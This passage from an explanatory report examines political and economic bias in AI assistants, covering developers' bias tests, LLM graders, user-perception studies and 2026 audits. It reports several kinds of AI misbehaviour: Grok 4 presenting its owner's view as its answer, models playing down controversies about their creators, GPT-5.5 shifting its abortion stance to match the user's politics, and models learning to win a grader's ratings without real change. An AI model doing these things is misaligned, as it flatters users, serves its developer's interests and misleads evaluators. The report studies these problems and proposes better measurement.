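Some economic policies affect developers directly. Strict AI regulation could raise their costs or keep out smaller competitors, and Google and Meta have both fought antitrust cases in the United States. A developer could therefore be neutral on income tax and still benefit if its model's answers lean against breaking up technology companies.

Some published rules address conflicts between the company's interests and its users'. OpenAI promises not to optimize answers for revenue, and Askell and colleagues write that Claude should not privilege Anthropic's interests when it helps users. Neither rule shows how a model answers questions about its developer's market power.

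The clearest sign of an owner's influence again comes from Grok. When reporters asked Grok 4 whether humans should colonize Mars, it first searched for Musk's latest posts on the subject and then gave his opinion as its main answer, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily. Mars is a central goal of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. The influence here came through a web search, and a handful of prompts is too few to show how common it was.

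Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by xAI's model, gives a more mixed picture. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Posztos, 2026) compared Grokipedia's biographies of 1,614 American politicians with Wikipedia's. For nine in ten Republicans and about half of Democrats, the Grokipedia version read as if a more conservative author had written it. On both sites, politicians with more conservative voting records had biographies that read as more conservative, but the relationship was about twice as steep on Grokipedia. Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent money got no extra slant, so the results don't suggest that Grokipedia favours the candidates Musk paid to support.

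There is little evidence about other developers. Some AI systems tend to play down controversies about their creators, but this tendency doesn't concern policy. Assistants' enthusiasm for AI as a field helps all developers equally. A brief search found no study that compares assistants' views on AI regulation or antitrust by developer.

Researchers could run such a study cheaply by asking several assistants about the same policy applied to different companies. Suppose Gemini supports breaking up Google in 20% of its answers and breaking up Meta in 50%, while assistants from companies other than Google and Meta do so in 45% and 50%. Support for breaking up Google is then 30 points lower than for breaking up Meta in Gemini's answers, but only 5 points lower in the other assistants' answers. The 25-point difference would be evidence that Gemini favours its own developer.

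## What developers' tests measure and miss

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish tests of political bias that check how a model handles political requests, for example whether it volunteers opinions, leaves out one side or helps one side more than the other. Neither company's tests measure which economic policies a model picks when it has to choose, so a model could do well on both and still have the lean that survey studies report.

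### OpenAI's test of everyday answers

OpenAI's October 2025 test used roughly 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics. The five ranged from an emotionally charged liberal question to an emotionally charged conservative one, with a neutral one in the middle. GPT-5 thinking, one of the models tested, also graded the responses for five kinds of bias.

| Kind of bias | What the grader looks for |
|---|---|
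| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's view, for instance by putting their words in scare quotes |
| User escalation | Amplifying the slant of the question |
| Personal political expression | Presenting a political opinion as the model's own |
| Asymmetric coverage | Stressing one side when the user hasn't asked for a one-sided answer |
| Political refusal | Declining to answer without a good reason |

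The result is a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, scored at worst 0.138 and 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the answers OpenAI prepared as examples of objectivity scored above zero, so the reduction in avoidable bias may be more than 30%.

The score measures the amount of bias, not its direction. A model that adds left-wing opinions to 10% of its answers would score the same as one that adds left-wing opinions to 5% and right-wing opinions to another 5%. The strong effect of charged liberal prompts shows how the models react to angry questions, but it doesn't show their position on any policy.

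In its written description, OpenAI doesn't say how many prompts concern economic policy. It drew the topics from the platforms of the main US parties and from cultural debates. The four it names are energy independence, immigration, gender roles and parenting. Party platforms also cover taxes and healthcare, so the test probably includes some economic questions. OpenAI breaks the results down by the slant of the prompt and the kind of bias, but not by subject.

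OpenAI also applied the grader to a sample of real conversations and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. An overall rate of 0.01% would be 10% of political responses if one response in 1,000 were political, or 1% if one in 100 were. OpenAI attributes the low figure partly to how rarely users ask politically slanted questions.

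OpenAI chose open-ended prompts because multiple-choice tests such as the Political Compass cover only a narrow part of everyday use and miss bias in framing or emphasis. Those limits are a good reason to add open-ended questions, but a weaker reason to leave out forced choices, which show preferences that may not appear in a balanced essay.

### Anthropic's paired requests

Anthropic published its automated test in November 2025. It gives a model pairs of requests that take opposite sides on the same topic, such as one in favour of Democratic healthcare policies and one in favour of Republican ones. The 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics and nine types of task, including persuasive essays, stories, jokes and analysis.

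Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three measures. On the main one, *even-handedness*, a pair passes if both answers are similarly helpful, detailed and well supported. The other two measure how often a model acknowledges opposing views and how often it refuses.

| Model | Even-handedness | Tested with a system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
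| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

The last column matters because Claude's system prompt includes instructions to be even-handed. Anthropic acknowledges that such prompts can noticeably change the result, so the instructions could account for part of Claude's lead over GPT-5. Gemini did slightly better than Claude without any such instructions.

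Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. Opus 4.1 refused 5% of requests and Sonnet 4.5 refused 3%, compared with 9% for Llama 4. The test gives every topic equal weight, focuses on American politics and covers only the first answer in a conversation.

Anthropic has kept running the test. In April 2026, it reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6, and announced a broader outside review of how its models handle free expression and politics. The newest scores found in a brief search are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), from September, so they don't cover Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3%, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Both models ran without a system prompt, so a change to the prompt can't explain the improvement. The score rose because the newer model was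 more even in how it treated requests for humorous political stories and for arguments to persuade the user. This doesn't show whether the model's own positions changed.

OpenAI has published less on political bias since its first report. *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated in October, refers to the 2025 test but gives no new figure. *GPT-5.6* (2026), a document on the safety of ChatGPT's default models, has no section on political bias. The model-safety section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers harmful requests, teenage users and images, but not politics.

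Neither OpenAI's 2025 report nor Anthropic's published evaluations compare base models with their post-trained versions, give results by training stage or report a separate economic score. A brief search found no such figures from other developers, though it didn't cover every system card. Anthropic could produce such figures because it saves copies of its models at various points in training, but it generally evaluates only the final models. Outsiders could calculate an economic score for finished models because Anthropic's prompts and grading instructions are public.

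### Equal help with a one-sided choice

An assistant can help users argue either side of a policy question equally well and still favour one side itself. In a hypothetical test, an assistant receives 50 pairs of requests about regulation. In one pair, one user wants an essay in favour of stricter capital requirements for banks and another wants an essay against them. The assistant writes 600 words for each, with equally good evidence and one sentence on the opposing case. It treats the other 49 pairs just as fairly, so its even-handedness score is 100%.

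The tester then asks the assistant to agree or disagree with 100 statements, 50 for more regulation and 50 for less. The assistant favors more regulation in every answer, so its stance score is -1, the leftmost point on Faulborn and colleagues' scale.

The two results are compatible because a model can help people argue both sides of a policy question equally well and still consistently favor one side when asked for its own position.

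Anthropic's test includes some requests for an opinion, such as whether the model would support a policy, and the answers could reveal a preference. But the assistant would pass these too if it answered each one by setting out both sides. Conversely, an assistant that divides its forced choices evenly would have a stance score of 0, but it would fail the even-handedness test if it wrote three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other.

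Gemini 2.5 Pro may be a real example. It scored highest on Anthropic's test, but Aldahoul and colleagues placed it to the left of the average strong Democrat on government taxes. Their tax scale may be unreliable, however. Models can also show preferences in other settings when asked directly to choose. ChatGPT and Gemini tend to favour certain parties when Danish users ask whom to vote for, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026).

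Which measure matters more depends on how people use the assistant. A student who wants help with a speech benefits from even-handedness. The assistant's own choice matters more when a town official asks for a single recommendation on rent rules, or when a company has an assistant rank hundreds of policy proposals and nobody reads the reasons.

### Models as graders

Critics object to using language models to grade political bias because a grader may miss biases it shares with the model it grades. If an answer on the minimum wage spends four paragraphs on higher pay and one clause on lost jobs, a grader that learned to write such answers may rate it as balanced. Using a grader from another company doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because most leading assistants lean in the same political direction.

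Justin Grimmer, a political scientist at Stanford, compared models with thousands of human judges. He told Fox Business in *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* that models can write more neutral answers when asked, but "can't assess bias in the same way that our respondents could".

Developers have practical reasons to use models as graders. Anthropic used to grade by hand and says that doing so for thousands of prompts would take far too much labour. Models are also more consistent than people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on whether a pair was even-handed 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. OpenAI used its example answers to check the grader's scores and refined the instructions over several rounds.

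The 92% is less impressive than it looks, because most pairs pass. The six models in Anthropic's comparison passed about 90% of pairs on average. If two graders each passed 90% of pairs at random, they would agree on

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

or 82% of them. Measured against that baseline, 92% agreement is a kappa of about 0.56, which is only moderate.

When Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts, GPT-5's grades differed most from Claude's on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer only noted that the issue was complex, or in which one side received a clearly more persuasive argument. Claude gave such pairs a failing grade. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on Claude's stricter reading of the instructions, which seems closer to what the test is meant to measure.

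Agreement between graders also can't show that they are right. Timoneda had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 score the positions in thousands of political answers. Their scores correlated at 0.92 with each other but at only 0.74 with a human coder's. The models may share a way of scoring political positions that differs from people's, but with only one human coder, the gap could also reflect that coder's inconsistency.

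Developers take a further risk when they train on their own tests. OpenAI designed its evaluation both to test and to train its models. If training rewards whatever the grader rates highly, the score can improve because the model has learned what earns high ratings, and users may notice no difference.

### How users perceive slant

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford used people as judges instead. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed the answers to more than 10,000 Americans (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). The respondents compared answers and judged whether one, both or neither was biased, and in which direction. They made 180,126 judgments, according to Fox Business.

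On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents from both parties saw nearly all the answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant, but Democrats also saw one in the models of seven of the eight companies, so Republicans' distrust of technology companies can't fully explain the result.

OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. xAI's models came second, despite the company's promise of neutrality. Google's and DeepSeek's models were, on average, statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Among individual models, respondents saw OpenAI's o3 as left-leaning on 27 topics and neutral on three, and a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro as left-leaning on six, right-leaning on three and neutral on 21.

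When the researchers told the models to be neutral, respondents found the answers less biased and of higher quality, and were more willing to use the models. The new answers contained more words such as "balance" and "complex". This result shows that a short instruction can change how slanted an answer seems, but not that it would change which of two tax plans a model chooses.

The questions included tariffs and school vouchers, but most of the topics Fox Business and Harrison list are social issues or foreign policy, such as gun control, the death penalty and whether Russia is an ally. The overall result is therefore weak evidence about models' positions on economic policy.

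Perceived slant is also a poor guide to accuracy. An answer that reports economists' doubts about rent control may sound right-wing to a tenant and still be correct. Hall acknowledges that users can see accurate answers as biased and inaccurate ones as neutral, and that a neutral tone can favour the status quo. He suggests that companies regularly survey small groups of users and train models to predict their reactions, though he doesn't think models can yet predict them accurately.

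Users' perceptions and developers' scores can also differ simply because they cover different conversations. OpenAI's estimate of 0.01% covers every kind of conversation, while Westwood and colleagues asked only about divisive topics. Axios noted in *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) that the public probably perceives more bias than researchers measure.

### Outside tests in 2026

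In June 2026, The Washington Post asked six assistants political questions and classified the arguments in their answers. The results below are from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

| Assistant | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya (from Gab, a right-wing social network) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
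| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Gemini gave both sides in 93% of its answers, and Claude did so in 57%. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other assistant, but it still leaned left more often than right.

GPT-5.5 supported higher taxes on the wealthy and a single-payer healthcare system, in which the government insures everyone. Aldahoul and colleagues, by contrast, had found most assistants near the median voter or further right on taxes. One answer can't overturn their result, but it adds to the doubts about their scale.

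The Decoder cautions that some right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus, so a one-sided answer isn't always biased. This argument is weaker for taxes on the wealthy, where much of the disagreement is about fairness.

The Post's result for Claude is compatible with Anthropic's scores of around 95%. Anthropic compares the help a model gives with opposing requests, while the Post counted which sides appeared in the answer to a question. A model could answer every plain question from the left and still write equally good essays for both sides on request.

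GPT-5.5's result is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's test, which is supposed to penalize one-sided coverage. But OpenAI tested an earlier model, GPT-5, with different questions. GPT-5.5 may be more one-sided than GPT-5, the Post's questions may have drawn out more one-sided answers, or the two tests may use different standards for what counts as one-sided. A result for GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's test would help decide between these explanations.

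Timoneda's September 2026 audit tested whether an assistant treats users differently once it knows their politics, which neither developer's evaluation covers. In 7,500 conversations with six assistants, a scripted user revealed an opinion over several messages, then asked a question and twice pressed for a direct answer. Two of the topics, abortion and Catalan independence, are politically contested. Answers that set out both sides without endorsing either counted as refusals, so the refusal rates are much higher than those in Anthropic's test.

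On abortion, GPT-5.5 took a position in 93% of its answers and adjusted it to the user's politics. On a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), its answers averaged 8.40 for strongly liberal users and 4.82 for strongly conservative ones. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and 3% of its answers to everyone else. Google's Gemma 4 never took a position.

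An average score would hide these patterns. An assistant that gave liberals an 8 and conservatives a 2 would average 5, the same as one that gave everybody a 5. The assistants also readily agreed with users about whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so their restraint on abortion isn't a general inability to take sides. Timoneda attributes that restraint to developers' choices.

The audit included no economic topic, so it can't show whether assistants adjust their answers on taxes in the same way. In Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, assistants did move towards the views of self-described conservatives and progressives on a broad set of survey questions. A simple next step would be to repeat Timoneda's test with a wealth tax in place of abortion.

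Refusals also limit outside tests. In Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly declined to answer the two political quizzes. A user may welcome that restraint, but researchers then can't use the quizzes to measure the models' economic lean.

Developers' tests can also miss bias in the sources an assistant finds online. OpenAI, for example, left web search out of its evaluation. The company Forum AI asked four leading chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Their answers on elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). That figure combines three kinds of failure, so it doesn't show how often the answers were politically biased.

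### A test that follows economic stance through training

A developer could add a test of economic stance to those it already runs. It would save a copy of the model before post-training, after supervised fine-tuning, after preference optimization and after reinforcement learning, and ask every copy the same questions. It would test the finished model with and without its system prompt.

The questions should cover taxes, welfare, regulation, trade, public ownership and competition separately, with equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing statements on each. They should also separate predictions about a policy's effects from judgments about whether it is worthwhile. The base model would need a few balanced examples to show it the format.

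The number of statements determines how small a shift the test can detect. If each of $n$ statements counts as -1 or 1, the standard error of the difference between two independently tested copies is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

The 95% margin of error could be as large as 0.51, about a quarter of the scale, with 30 statements on regulation, but at most 0.20 with 200. Giving both copies the same statements usually reduces the margin further. A test with only a few economic questions would detect only the largest shifts, even if it contained hundreds of questions on other subjects.

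The developer should report stance alongside the share of neutral answers and the even-handedness score. These made-up results for regulation show why.

| Copy of the model | Stance, all answers | Neutral answers | Stance, answers that take a side | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | -0.05 | 10% | -0.06 | Not measured |
| After supervised fine-tuning | -0.30 | 15% | -0.35 | 85% |
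| After preference optimization | -0.20 | 45% | -0.36 | 96% |
| Finished model with system prompt | -0.10 | 70% | -0.33 | 98% |

The stance among answers that take a side hardly changed after supervised fine-tuning. The model took sides less often and became better at helping both camps, so someone who saw only the first and last columns of numbers would wrongly conclude that the later steps had removed most of the lean.

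Forced-choice questions can be scored without a grader, which avoids much of the dispute over self-grading. For written answers, the developer could have equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning people rate a sample, and use a model to rate the rest only if it predicts both groups' ratings well. Repeating part of the test with users who reveal their politics would show whether answers that are neutral on average differ with the user's politics.
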